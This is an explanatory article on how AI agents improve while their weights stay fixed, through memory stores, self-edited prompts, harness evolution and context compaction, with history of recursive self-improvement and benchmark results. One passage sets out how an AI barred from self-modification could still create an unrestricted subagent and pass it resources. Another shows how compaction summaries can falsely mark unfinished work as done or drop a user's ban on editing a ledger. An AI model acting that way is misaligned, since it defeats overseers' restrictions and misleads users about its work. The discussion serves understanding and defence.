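# How AI systems can improve themselves through context and memory while their weights stay fixed

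## What it means for an AI system to improve while its weights stay fixed

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers usually don't change a model's weights after they train and release it, so it answers its millionth question with the same weights as its first. The systems that people build around these models can still improve with use. They can keep notes on what went wrong, rewrite the instructions that the model reads at the start of each job, and build a library of facts and procedures to search later. *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* (Wang, 2026) gives examples of what a system can learn this way: where to find useful information, which tool to choose, and how to check that a task is finished.

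Improvement with fixed weights is related to, but more modest than, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and the better version does the next redesign. Writers now often use the same words for both, which makes it hard to tell what a given system does.

### The parts, and one example

A model's *weights* are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and large models have billions of them. The model processes text as *tokens*, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step, it uses its weights and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again.

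The *context* is the text a model reads before it produces its next output, and the *context window* is the most it can read at once. Context matters so much because of *in-context learning*, the model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. If a model is given three past questions, each with the correct database query, it will usually write the query for a fourth in the same manner, with the right table names and date format. The effect disappears when the examples are removed. As the model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a *key-value cache*, and later tokens draw on them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes this cache as an associative memory whose effect resembles a temporary change of weights. The trained weights don't change, and the effect lasts only as long as the cache.

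Suppose a company wants a system that answers staff questions about its sales database every day. A model alone only produces text, so the company needs an *agent*, which is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can act, see the result and act again. For example, when someone asks what German customers spent in March, the model writes a query. An ordinary program runs the query on the database and pastes the result or error message into the context. The model reads that and either tries again or answers.

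The ordinary program, called the *harness*, builds the context, runs the tools and stores the files. Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction*, a newsletter article from September 2026, uses the term slightly more broadly to include the prompts and the memory. It also mentions an experiment in which changes to this broader harness raised a model's pass rate from 40 to 62 percent while the model stayed the same.

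On Monday the agent reports a figure for Germany that is a hundred times too large. A colleague points out that the table holds amounts in cents and includes test accounts that should be excluded, and the agent corrects its answer. On Tuesday a new session begins with an empty context, and the agent makes both mistakes again. It lacks *memory*, meaning information that an agent has written down and that later sessions can read. The files or database that hold this information are the *memory store*. With a memory store, the agent would end Monday's session by writing a two-line note about the cents and the test accounts. On Tuesday the harness would put that note into the context, and the agent's first answer would be right.

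*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a memory-based self-improving agent in almost exactly this way, as one that learns from a stream of tasks and improves over time by maintaining a bank of textual memories.

### A scheme for the whole loop

Two lines describe what happened to the database agent. The letter t numbers the tasks.

```
output(t) = f( weights, task(t), context(t), memory(t) )

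context(t+1), memory(t+1) = u( weights, task(t), context(t), memory(t),
                               output(t), feedback(t) )
```

The function f is the model running inside its harness. The function u is the update that follows the task, and feedback is whatever the agent found out about its answer, such as an error message, a test result, or the colleague's complaint. The weights have no index t because they are constant. Here, a *fixed model* is one whose weights and learning algorithm do not change during the period under discussion.

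In the typical design, the update u is the same model called again with an instruction such as "record anything that would have helped", so it needs no second, more capable system. The weights therefore enter both lines. They limit how well the agent answers and how well it judges what lesson to draw from a failure, so a model that misunderstands why its query failed will record the wrong explanation.

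The model's only input is its context. Memory affects an output only when the harness copies some of it into the context, or when the agent searches the store and reads the results, so a note that no later session retrieves has no use. Separating context and memory in the notation is still useful because memory persists between sessions and context does not.

| Part | In the database agent | When the task ends |
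| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The released model | Stay, unchanged |
| Task | "What did German customers spend in March?" | Goes |
| Working part of the context | Queries tried, errors, results | Goes, unless the agent wrote something down |
| Standing part of the context | Instructions and lessons that the harness loads every morning | Stays, and the agent may edit it |
| Memory store | Notes on tables, old corrections, saved queries | Stays, and the agent may edit it |
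| Harness code | The program that runs queries and loads files | Stays; usually only people edit it |

Ren and colleagues make the same division in different notation. They write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A separate transient state, X, covers the cache, intermediate plans and short-term working notes, which the system normally discards when a task ends. They define self-improvement as a durable, though not necessarily irreversible, update to θ or Σ that is based on a signal from the agent's own operation. Changes to X alone don't qualify, even if they help at the time.

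The second line of the scheme also depends on an instruction that tells the model how to write its notes. If that instruction is in the harness, where the agent can't change it, the agent collects notes but its procedure for learning stays the same. If the instruction is in a file that u can edit, the agent can also change how it learns. Much of the argument over the word "recursive" is about this difference.

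### Recursive self-improvement in the classical sense

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Yampolskiy (2015), which quotes Good, also quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who similarly expected a rapid evolutionary process once a program could improve "both itself and its model of itself".

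*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to a 2007 chapter by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defined a "seed AI" as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky developed the idea in a series of blog posts in late 2008, including one titled "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) summarises the idea as a feedback loop in which an AI uses its present intelligence to improve the cognitive machinery that produces that intelligence. According to the summary in LessWrong's later rerun of the 1 December post, a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM", Yudkowsky's word for a runaway jump, when applied to itself. Progress at a roughly human pace would be very unlikely.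 The economist Robin Hanson disagreed and expected improvements to accumulate slowly. Their exchange later became a book by Hanson and Yudkowsky.

*Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, defines the property as improving "one's own ability of making self-improvements". An agent can improve without having this property, and the entry expects such an agent to improve linearly, while a recursive one would improve exponentially. The entry doesn't derive that expectation, but the definition doesn't depend on it. Classical recursive self-improvement changes the weights, changes the learning algorithm that sets them, or replaces the whole model with a successor. The cleanest formal version is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine of 2003. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the machine may rewrite any part of its own code,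 including the parts that search for rewrites and check proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected future reward.

### Getting better without rewriting oneself

The same LessWrong entry gives human history as its example of improvement that is *not* recursive. People have made enormous progress in about fifty thousand years by passing knowledge and infrastructure from one generation to the next, without changing their brains. The entry predicts that this progress will reach a limit if people never learn to modify their brains, because new discoveries will eventually require more knowledge than anyone can acquire in a lifetime.

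An agent with fixed weights and a growing memory store is in much the same position. Its notes correspond to inherited knowledge, its weights to the brain, and its context window to a lifetime, because the window limits how much of the notes the agent can take in for any one task. If the entry is right about people, this kind of memory should improve the agent a great deal at first, but the gains should eventually stop.

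John Storrs Hall had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines the "bootstrap fallacy", a dictum among AI researchers that the notion of a machine improving itself without bound is a mistake. Hall asked whether there is a level of learning ability at which a program can keep improving itself without limit, and he called that hypothetical level "universality". He distinguished it from human-level ability, because a human might build an AI equal to a human, and that AI might build another, without any of them being able to improve further. He also distinguished it from speed, because a faster machine running the same program has the same upper limit.

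The arguments against universality had some merit. Animals learn, but chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI however long they work at it, and individual humans don't show runaway growth either. The learning programs built over half a century had all stalled. The best known, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, invented concepts and heuristics and then, as Hall puts it, ran out of steam. A theoretical argument also implied that every usable learner should be limited. Any learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in leaning toward some hypotheses over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one makes it too slow for realistically large problems.

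Hall also gathered several arguments for universality, including ones from evolution, biological self-reproduction and the gulf between humans and chimpanzees. He found the example of the scientific community most compelling. A single scientist can commit information to long-term memory only slowly, ages, and dies. Science as a whole has none of these limits, and Hall could see no upper bound on what it might learn. The example also addresses the objection about bias, because an individual can get stuck in a wrong way of seeing, but a community tries many and eventually someone's fits. Since a machine with human-level intelligence could emulate a scientific community, Hall concluded that universality is possible. He also concluded that any takeoff would be slower than others feared, because it would need a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists before the feedback could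 run without limit.

Hall's best example, the scientific community, is a case of improvement without self-modification, although he did not describe it that way. Scientists write things down, read what others wrote, and correct it, all without editing their neurons. It is less clear whether the example carries over to a fixed model with a notebook. According to Hall, the scientific community works because its members have different biases. A lone agent reads and writes every note with the same weights, so it is more like a single scientist who has become set in his ways. Running many copies doesn't obviously help, since the copies share their biases. Outside feedback, such as a database error or a colleague's complaint, supplies some of the correction that other scientists would.

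The difference between self-improvement and self-modification also matters for safety. Developers who worry about an AI rewriting itself might lock its code and weights, but the AI could still create a subagent without that restriction and hand its resources over to it. It could also leave itself unchanged and change the process around it, much as a commuter can get to their desk sooner by arranging to work from home instead of training to run faster. The database agent could do this innocently by asking the data team to rename a confusing column. Its answers would improve with no change to its weights, context or memory.

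A harness can now start a subagent by calling the same model again with a different context, and nobody involved needs to understand how the model works inside. This weakens the objection that an AI couldn't build a strong subagent without understanding its own design, an objection that had more force before agents became common. So a rule against self-modification, on its own, does little to stop a system from becoming more capable. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement*, an earlier taxonomy, similarly lists six levels and treats learning, running many copies and acquiring resources as each separate from writing code.

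### How far the name stretches

The term "recursive self-improvement" has widened since 2008. Weng notes that it may now mean a model rewriting its own weights or, more broadly, a model improving the training pipeline and deployment system to enable a better successor. Cunningham quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in 2026 distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI tools produce compounding gains in the laboratories' own productivity. DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that by June 2026 OpenAI had written of early signs of recursive self-improvement in its existing systems, while many observers stressed how far agents that write code under human direction are from recursive self-improvement.

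The wide usage is misleading because it carries conclusions about one process over to another. Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden jump relied on a mind that sees and understands its own algorithm and edits it directly. In automated AI research, a model that curates training data, tunes parameters or builds practice environments works on a black box, as a human researcher does, and often on a different model from itself. It may know that its working memory is too small without knowing how to enlarge it. The feedback is also slower. A self-transparent AI might see how its own goals are encoded and preserve them, but an automated researcher would face the problem of aligning its successor just as people do. Automated research could still move very fast, but showing that requires evidence about automated research itself.

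A fixed model with memory fits neither description. It cannot inspect its weights, so it lacks the transparency of the 2008 picture, and it does not build a successor. But the same system writes the notes and later reads them, and this cycle can be completed within a day.

In 2026 writers disagreed over whether improvement with fixed weights should be called recursive. Xiaobo Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, present the evolution of an agent's harness as a way to get recursive self-improvement without updating weights, but report that the gains are unreliable and costly. Philipp Schmid, in a 2026 post titled *Recursive Self-Improvement*, takes a middle position. He writes that agents can already study their failed runs, change their own instructions and tools in response, and keep the changes that pass a test, which he calls "a narrow version" of Good's loop. Others use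 the term more strictly. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, writes that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. Gradient Flow separates continual learning, where experience makes a system better next time, from bounded self-improvement, where the system helps turn experience into a tested and lasting change, and reserves "recursive" for systems that improve the process generating the improvements. A system can do any one of these without the others. In *I Built a Self-Improving AI Agent. Here Is What Made It Learn*, Jozefiak (2026) credits his personal agent's progress over six months to the loop of corrections, not to the memory feature itself.

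Much of this disagreement is about words, and the scheme settles that part. A note about cents changes memory(t+1) but leaves u as it was, so the agent has improved without anything recursive happening. A note that reads "when a figure is wrong, record the cause and not just the corrected number" changes how the agent writes every later note. Ren and colleagues allow for this with what they call a meta-level skill, a saved routine that acts on the agent's own configuration. Once the agent starts improving such a routine, the improver is changing along with the system it improves. Persistent memory alone therefore does not make improvement recursive, though some contents of memory might. Even then, someone has to show that the later updates are better, not just different.

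### Where the boundary cases fall

The test for each case below is whether the change outlasts the task while the weights stay fixed. The last column concerns recursion only.

| Case | Outlasts the task? | Weights fixed? | Within the subject? | Changes how later updates happen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retry within one task | No | Yes | No | No |
| Saved note | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the note is about learning |
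| Agent edits its own prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the prompt governs updates |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Hyperagents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SEAL | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Retrying a task does not by itself change an AI system, even if the second attempt is better. Suppose the database agent sends a query, gets an error about a missing column, and uses the error to write a better query. What it found out is only in the working part of the context, so tomorrow it will ask for the same missing column. If it saves the column's real name before the session closes, that note is the smallest change that counts as a change to the system. The change is an improvement only if later answers get better, and a confident but wrong note makes them worse.

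Editing a prompt counts as self-improvement when the agent makes the edit. If an engineer reads the logs and rewrites the instructions by hand, the system has improved while its weights stayed fixed, but this is ordinary maintenance. In many real systems, a person supplies the correction and the agent decides what to write down. These systems also count, because the person's correction serves as feedback and the agent still performs the update.

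Some agents go further and edit their own harness code. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, from 2023, is an early example. It starts with a small "improver", a program that takes another program and a scoring function, asks a language model several times for a better version, and returns the best one. STOP then runs the improver on the improver's own code. The improved version produced significantly better programs than the original across a small set of tasks. Along the way, the model, GPT-4, proposed known search strategies such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. The paper does not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself stayed unaltered.

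The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, scales the idea up and replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's machine with tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that keeps a growing archive of agents. It takes an agent from the archive, lets it modify its own code, scores the new agent on tasks and adds it to the archive. The underlying model stays frozen, and only the harness evolves. The recursion is only partial, because the agents don't edit the procedure that manages the archive and picks the next parent. The method also relies on the tasks being coding tasks, since an agent that gets better at coding gets better at editing itself. The newsletter *algorithm blues 46* points out that this overlap is missing in work such as reviewing scientific papers or designing rewards for robots.

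Hyperagents, which followed in 2026, removes that dependence by putting the part that does the task and the part that proposes modifications into a single program and making both editable. When the researchers moved the system to grading Olympiad-level mathematics, on which it had not trained, it improved, while earlier approaches without an editable improver did not. The system added a persistent memory and a way of tracking performance, among other things, to its own improvement process, and these additions carried over to other domains and accumulated across runs. This case comes closest to the LessWrong definition of those with fixed weights.

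SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), a method that MIT researchers published in 2025, improves a model by changing its weights. The model reads new material and writes its own training text from it, sometimes with the training settings as well. A fine-tuning run then updates the weights on that text, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing text that raises its later scores. This is self-improvement by any ordinary standard, and it has a better claim to be called "recursive" than a folder of notes does. It is a different subject because weight changes behave differently from changes to notes. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slow, expensive, stable and global in their effects, and scaffold updates as faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context. A person can open the note about cents, read it and delete it, but nobody can do that with the same fact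 once it is spread across billions of weights.

The weights behind a deployed system can also change. If a provider trains its next model on the notes that agents have collected, what was stored in memory becomes part of the weights. If a vendor switches to a newer model overnight, the database agent may answer better the next morning even though its memory store is unchanged. Attributing an improvement to memory therefore requires knowing which model was running on which day.

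## Summarising a long task so that work can continue

The note about cents preserves a lesson between sessions. A long job can also require an agent to preserve information within a single session. Suppose the finance team asks the database agent to match a year of invoices against payments, country by country, without changing the ledger. After two hundred queries, the job is half done and the record of the work no longer fits in the context window. *Compaction* means replacing the older part of that record with a summary to free space for the agent to continue.

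### Why the full record can't simply stay

Shortening the record can save computation and money even before the window is full. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the context holds 200,000 tokens after a hundred steps. The model works from the whole context at every step, so the run adds up to about 10 million tokens of input. The key-value cache avoids most of the recomputation, but every new token still draws on all the earlier ones. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) points out that each output token therefore takes more computation as the conversation grows. Providers may also charge higher rates for long prompts. According to *GPT-6 Astra Review*, a blog post, OpenAI doubles that model's input price and raises its output price by half when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens.

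Accuracy falls too, usually well before the window is full. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Much of the loss came from made-up answers. GLM 4.5 Air, for example, made up answers about things absent from the documents 3.4 percent of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4 percent at 128,000. Stronger models decline later. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million on GraphWalks, a test of following links through a large graph. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1 over the same range.

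How fast accuracy falls as inputs grow depends on the task. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Even at the greatest length, the strongest models were nearly perfect at recall, where the answer appears somewhere in the text. They did much worse at learning patterns from many past observations and at state tracking, which means working out the result of a long series of changes, such as what a file contains after many edits. Scores on both abilities fell by as much as 80 percent between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, frontier models often did no better than naive baselines at tracking coins, cups or market orders. The researchers told the models not to write code for the tracking tasks, though a real agent could. Still, an agent halfway through a long job is mostly tracking state, such as which invoices match, which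 queries failed and what remains to be done.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, which handled several long inputs well until the tasks became harder. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), an agent benchmark, most models solved over 70 percent of tasks at 8,000 tokens, but average accuracy fell quickly at longer lengths. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle of the context.

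None of this proves that cutting text helps, because a cut can remove what the agent needs. *FronTalk* (2026) tests this more directly by having a model build a web page over many turns of feedback. On a subset of 12 dialogues, shrinking the context window improved Claude 4 Sonnet's results, even at a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model still did worse than when it received the whole request at once.

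### One compaction, step by step

The procedure is short enough to write out.

```
if window - length(context) < threshold:
    summary = model(context + "summarise so that the work can continue")
    context = instructions + summary + last k steps
```

The harness checks the context's length before each step. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave their models windows of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens and started compaction when fewer than 10,240 tokens remained. Compaction has to start before the window is full because the summary needs space in it too. Starting early keeps the context small but means compacting more often. The agent usually stops while the model writes each summary, and each summary can lose information. Starting later preserves more information, but each step gets slower as the context grows. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as now a routine part of long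 runs rather than a last resort.

The model then reads the whole context and a fixed instruction to summarise it. In CompactionRL, the summary should cover the original goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and plausible next steps. For the invoice job, a useful summary would list the countries already finished, the queries that timed out, and the supplier that appears under two names.

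Some methods keep part of the context word for word instead of summarising it. CompactionRL keeps the last two steps, each action with its result, because the agent is most likely to need exact details from what it has just done. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) keeps only the last step, along with the task instruction. In CompactionRL, the rebuilt context begins with the general system prompt and includes the user's request only as restated in the summary. In the invoice job, the agent could therefore lose the ban on changing the ledger if the summary omits or misstates it.

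The agent continues the task in a new window that starts with this shorter context. When that window fills, the model summarises everything in it, including the previous summary. After the second compaction, the earliest facts have therefore been summarised at least twice.

### Other ways to make room

A single running summary is simple and works for any kind of task, but it mixes everything the agent knows into one text that the model rewrites each time. Another method deletes old tool results and keeps the rest word for word, which takes less compute because it needs no model call. Query outputs and file listings take up much of an agent's context, and the agent can often fetch them again. However, *LOCA-bench* found that cutting off earlier content forced agents to repeat tool calls to recover it. Some results, such as a web page that has since changed, can't be recovered.

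An agent can also *fold* a finished subtask. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a call that pauses the current context and opens a fresh child context for a subproblem. When the child finishes, it returns only its answer to the parent. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same arrangement. The database agent could open one child per country and receive twelve short results without loading the hundreds of queries behind them. This works well when the parts are independent. But if the child for France finds that a supplier has two names and returns only a total, the child for Belgium has to find this out again.

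Recursive language models (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keep the full text outside the context from the start, as a variable in a running Python session. The model first sees only the text's length, a short extract from its beginning and instructions for accessing it. It then writes code to search or slice the text, and this code can call a model on any slice, in a loop if necessary. Only a short extract of each printed result enters the context. "Recursive" here means that a model calls itself on parts of a text, while its weights and procedures stay the same.

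The researchers compared GPT-5 alone, an agent that repeatedly compacts its input, and an RLM with one level of calls.

| Task | Input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction agent | RLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 (did not fit) | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG: classify and count nearly every line | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
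| OOLONG-Pairs: compare nearly every pair of lines | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

The last row shows that the size of the context window is only part of the problem. An input of 32,000 tokens fits easily, but GPT-5 can't compare every pair of lines in it without help, and a summary that omits a line loses every pair containing that line. The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction, because the researchers used the much weaker GPT-5-nano for the summaries to save money, while the RLM used GPT-5-mini for its calls. Much of the gain also comes from storing the text outside the context window, not from recursion. An RLM that couldn't make any calls still scored 88.0 on the research questions, and OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, reached 94.0 when the documents were in a file. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) also lets the model query the text with code without requiring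 it to call itself.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the experiment with two open models and got mixed results. When asked to find a single phrase in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 100 percent alone, 85 as an RLM and 70 with a second level of calls, and the time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. In one failed run, it had to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text but answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6 to 60.0, while DeepSeek rose from 0 to 42.1, though the zero was at least partly due to answers in the wrong format. Each condition had only 20 questions and one run, so the exact figures mean little. Zhang and colleagues also found that deeper recursion raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs, to 76.0 at three levels, but often hurt Qwen3-Coder, whose code had more syntax errors. Prime Intellect, a company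 that has made RLMs a major focus of its research, calls them the simplest and most flexible form of context folding. They seem to suit dense tasks and models that write reliable code, but an ordinary search is better for simple lookups.

### What repeated summaries lose

Suppose that each summary preserves a share r of the facts the agent still needs. After n summaries the surviving share is

```
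s(n) = r^n        0.95^20 = 0.36        0.99^20 = 0.82
```

Losses compound when a task is summarised repeatedly. If each round keeps 95 percent of the important facts, half are gone after roughly 14 rounds and about 36 percent remain after 20. At 99 percent, about 82 percent remain after 20 rounds, and it takes roughly 69 to lose half. The effect on the task can be worse, since many tasks fail if a single fact is missing. If a job needs ten facts and each survives each round independently with probability 0.99, all ten survive three rounds only 74 percent of the time.

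The formula overestimates the loss because it assumes that every fact is equally likely to be dropped. A model will probably repeat the goal in every summary but drop an odd detail in the first. If 90 percent of the facts always survive and each of the others has a 50 percent chance of surviving each summary, the first summary still keeps 95 percent of the facts, but about 90 percent remain after 20 summaries, compared with 36 percent under the formula.

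It also leaves out recovery. An agent can rerun a query, reopen a file or look in the original record. If it recovers a share q of the missing facts after each summary, then

```
s(n+1) = r·s(n) + q·(1 - r·s(n))
```

and s settles at q / (1 - r(1 - q)). With r at 0.95 and q at only 0.2, the decline stops at 83 percent. So a harness should keep the full record even when the model no longer reads it. The agent must also notice that something is missing, which is hard when the summary reads smoothly, and must be able to find it, which is a matter of searching a memory store.

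OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. With that model, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can keep notes across context windows instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary, and it can search earlier windows. This raises r for details in the notes and q for the rest. A list of lessons can also lose details when a model repeatedly rewrites it, a failure known as context collapse.

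### Training models to summarise

The quality of summaries varies a great deal between models. Li and colleagues used GLM-4.7-Flash as the working model throughout and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the agent solved 49.0 percent with the weakest summariser, 50.5 percent with its own summaries and 55.5 percent with the best summariser. The agent's work was summarised about once per task on average.

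Developers can therefore gain from training models to summarise. This training changes the weights before release, and the released model then writes its summaries with fixed weights. Two earlier methods, MemAgent and MEM1, use reinforcement learning to teach a model to carry a compact memory through a long task. According to Li and colleagues, ReSum trains the agent on runs that include summaries but does not train the summariser.

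CompactionRL trains a model both to write summaries and to work from them. The model attempts a task, compacting its context up to three times. Every part of the run, including the summaries, receives the same reward based on whether the final answer is correct, so nobody has to define a good summary. On a sample of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the method raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 50.5 to 56.0 percent and that of the larger GLM-4.5-Air from 59.8 to 66.4. When the researchers left the summaries out of the training signal, the scores were 54.5 and 64.5, so most of the gain came from practice at working from summaries and a smaller part from writing better ones. Including the summaries in training mattered more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, where GLM-4.7-Flash scored 20.2 with them and 12.4 without. The developers also used CompactionRL to train GLM-5.2.

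One reward at the end of a long run says little about which summary helped. RECAP adds a more local signal. During training the full record still exists, so the researchers can compare what the model would do next with the record and with the summary. They measure the difference at each later output token:

```
distortion = sum over tokens of KL( p(token | compacted context) || p(token | full context) )
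```

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Training rewards summaries that cause little distortion and pushes the model's later actions toward those it would have taken with the full record. The researchers tested this on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, using SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions to be answered from a fixed collection of documents.

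| Qwen3.5-4B | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As released, no compaction | 128,000 | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| As released, with compaction | 32,000 | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Trained on task success, with compaction | 32,000 | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| RECAP, with compaction | 32,000 | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| Trained on task success, no compaction | 128,000 | 63.8 | 55.5 |

Training also makes the model better at the tasks themselves, so the fair measure is the gap between its scores with and without compaction. On BrowseComp-Plus, the gap shrank from 8.5 points to 1.0. On SWE-bench, it went from 4.0 to 4.4, so RECAP improved the agent there without reducing the loss from compaction. More frequent compaction did little further damage on the research questions, where accuracy stayed between 60 and 63 percent with windows of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens and the same total budget. Those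 runs used about seven summaries at most, well short of twenty.

ACON improves summaries without changing the weights. According to *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), it looks for tasks that an agent completes with the full context but fails with a compressed one. It compares the two runs and rewrites the compression guidelines so that the next summary keeps what the failed run lacked. A deployed agent could in principle do this for itself, and so improve part of its own update procedure.

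### How a bad summary shows

Repeated work is the most easily measured sign of a poor summary. If a summary omits a failed command or a file's path, the agent tries the command or searches for the file again. Jiang and colleagues found that RECAP cut the average number of tool calls on BrowseComp-Plus from 23.4 to 19.9 compared with training on task success alone, and they suggest this is because the agent took fewer redundant actions. A harness can flag any query or file read that duplicates one from before the last compaction.

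A dropped constraint is more dangerous because the work continues with no visible problem. The agent in the invoice job may find a duplicate payment and delete it from the ledger. Keeping the original instruction word for word prevents this. It does not preserve a correction that a user made at step 90, so the harness should also copy later user messages, or at least those that restrict what the agent may do.

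A summary can also record an unfinished step as finished. Suppose the query for French invoices timed out partway and the summary reads "France: matched". The error message is no longer in the context, so nothing in the next window contradicts the claim. Asking the model whether France is finished won't help, because it can only consult the same summary. The claim has to be checked against the database or the original log, for example by comparing the number of matched invoices with the number in the table. A harness can also record completed steps itself, from test results and tool outputs, and leave the model to summarise only the rest.

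### When compaction improves the work

An agent that fills its context window must stop unless it can compact its record, so almost any usable summary is an improvement. But in these experiments, untrained compaction at best performed about as well as a window large enough for the whole record. GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.8 percent of the SWE-bench sample with compaction and 59.5 percent with a single 160,000-token window, while Qwen3.5-4B was less accurate with compaction on both its benchmarks.

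A summary can beat the full record only if it removes text that was hurting the model's performance, as in the FronTalk dialogues, or if the model has been trained for compaction. After CompactionRL, GLM-4.5-Air scored 66.4 percent with compaction, against 64.0 percent for a version trained and tested with the long window. Part of that lead may come from the compaction run's four windows of 80,000 tokens, which together hold twice as much as the single window of 160,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a larger gain on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness, where it could carry notes forward, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used compaction. The second harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, so the gain can't be credited to compaction alone.

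Even a perfect summary of this year's invoice job would be a poor memory for next year's, because it mixes progress notes with lasting facts. The note "French invoices done up to March" is essential for continuing this job but useless afterwards, while the fact that one supplier appears under two names will still be worth knowing next year.

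## Turning experience into written lessons and instructions

An agent can keep a lasting fact, such as the supplier's two names, by adding it to the instructions it reads at the start of every task. It is hard to write something that will still help on a different task, and to add it without damaging the existing instructions.

### Writing a reflection after a failed attempt

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a model writes a reflection explaining what went wrong. If the agent fails after thirty actions, the result alone doesn't show which ones to change, so the reflection gives the model's guess. The reflection goes into the context for the next attempt, and the loop repeats until the evaluator accepts one. The agent keeps only its last one to three reflections so they fit in the context window.

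One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played as text. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, picked up the mug, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp. It still took the mug first, so it probably succeeded because it had noted the lamp's location, with little help from the diagnosis.

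*Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classes Reflexion as adaptation within one task because its gains disappear when the next task begins. For example, knowing where a lamp is in one room does not help in another. The paper contrasts this with an agent that learned after fourteen exploratory steps that it could clean an object in a sink basin without turning on the tap, a lesson that applies to every cleaning task in ALFWorld.

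With up to 12 attempts per task, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts. On 100 questions that require reading several Wikipedia pages, reflections added 8 percentage points beyond what the agent gained from seeing a transcript of its last attempt. But in that experiment the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer matched the official one, which a deployed agent can rarely find out.

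The method also clearly failed in some tests. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't helpful. StarChat-beta, a weak open model, solved 26 percent of a set of programming problems with or without reflections.

### Carrying lessons from one problem to the next

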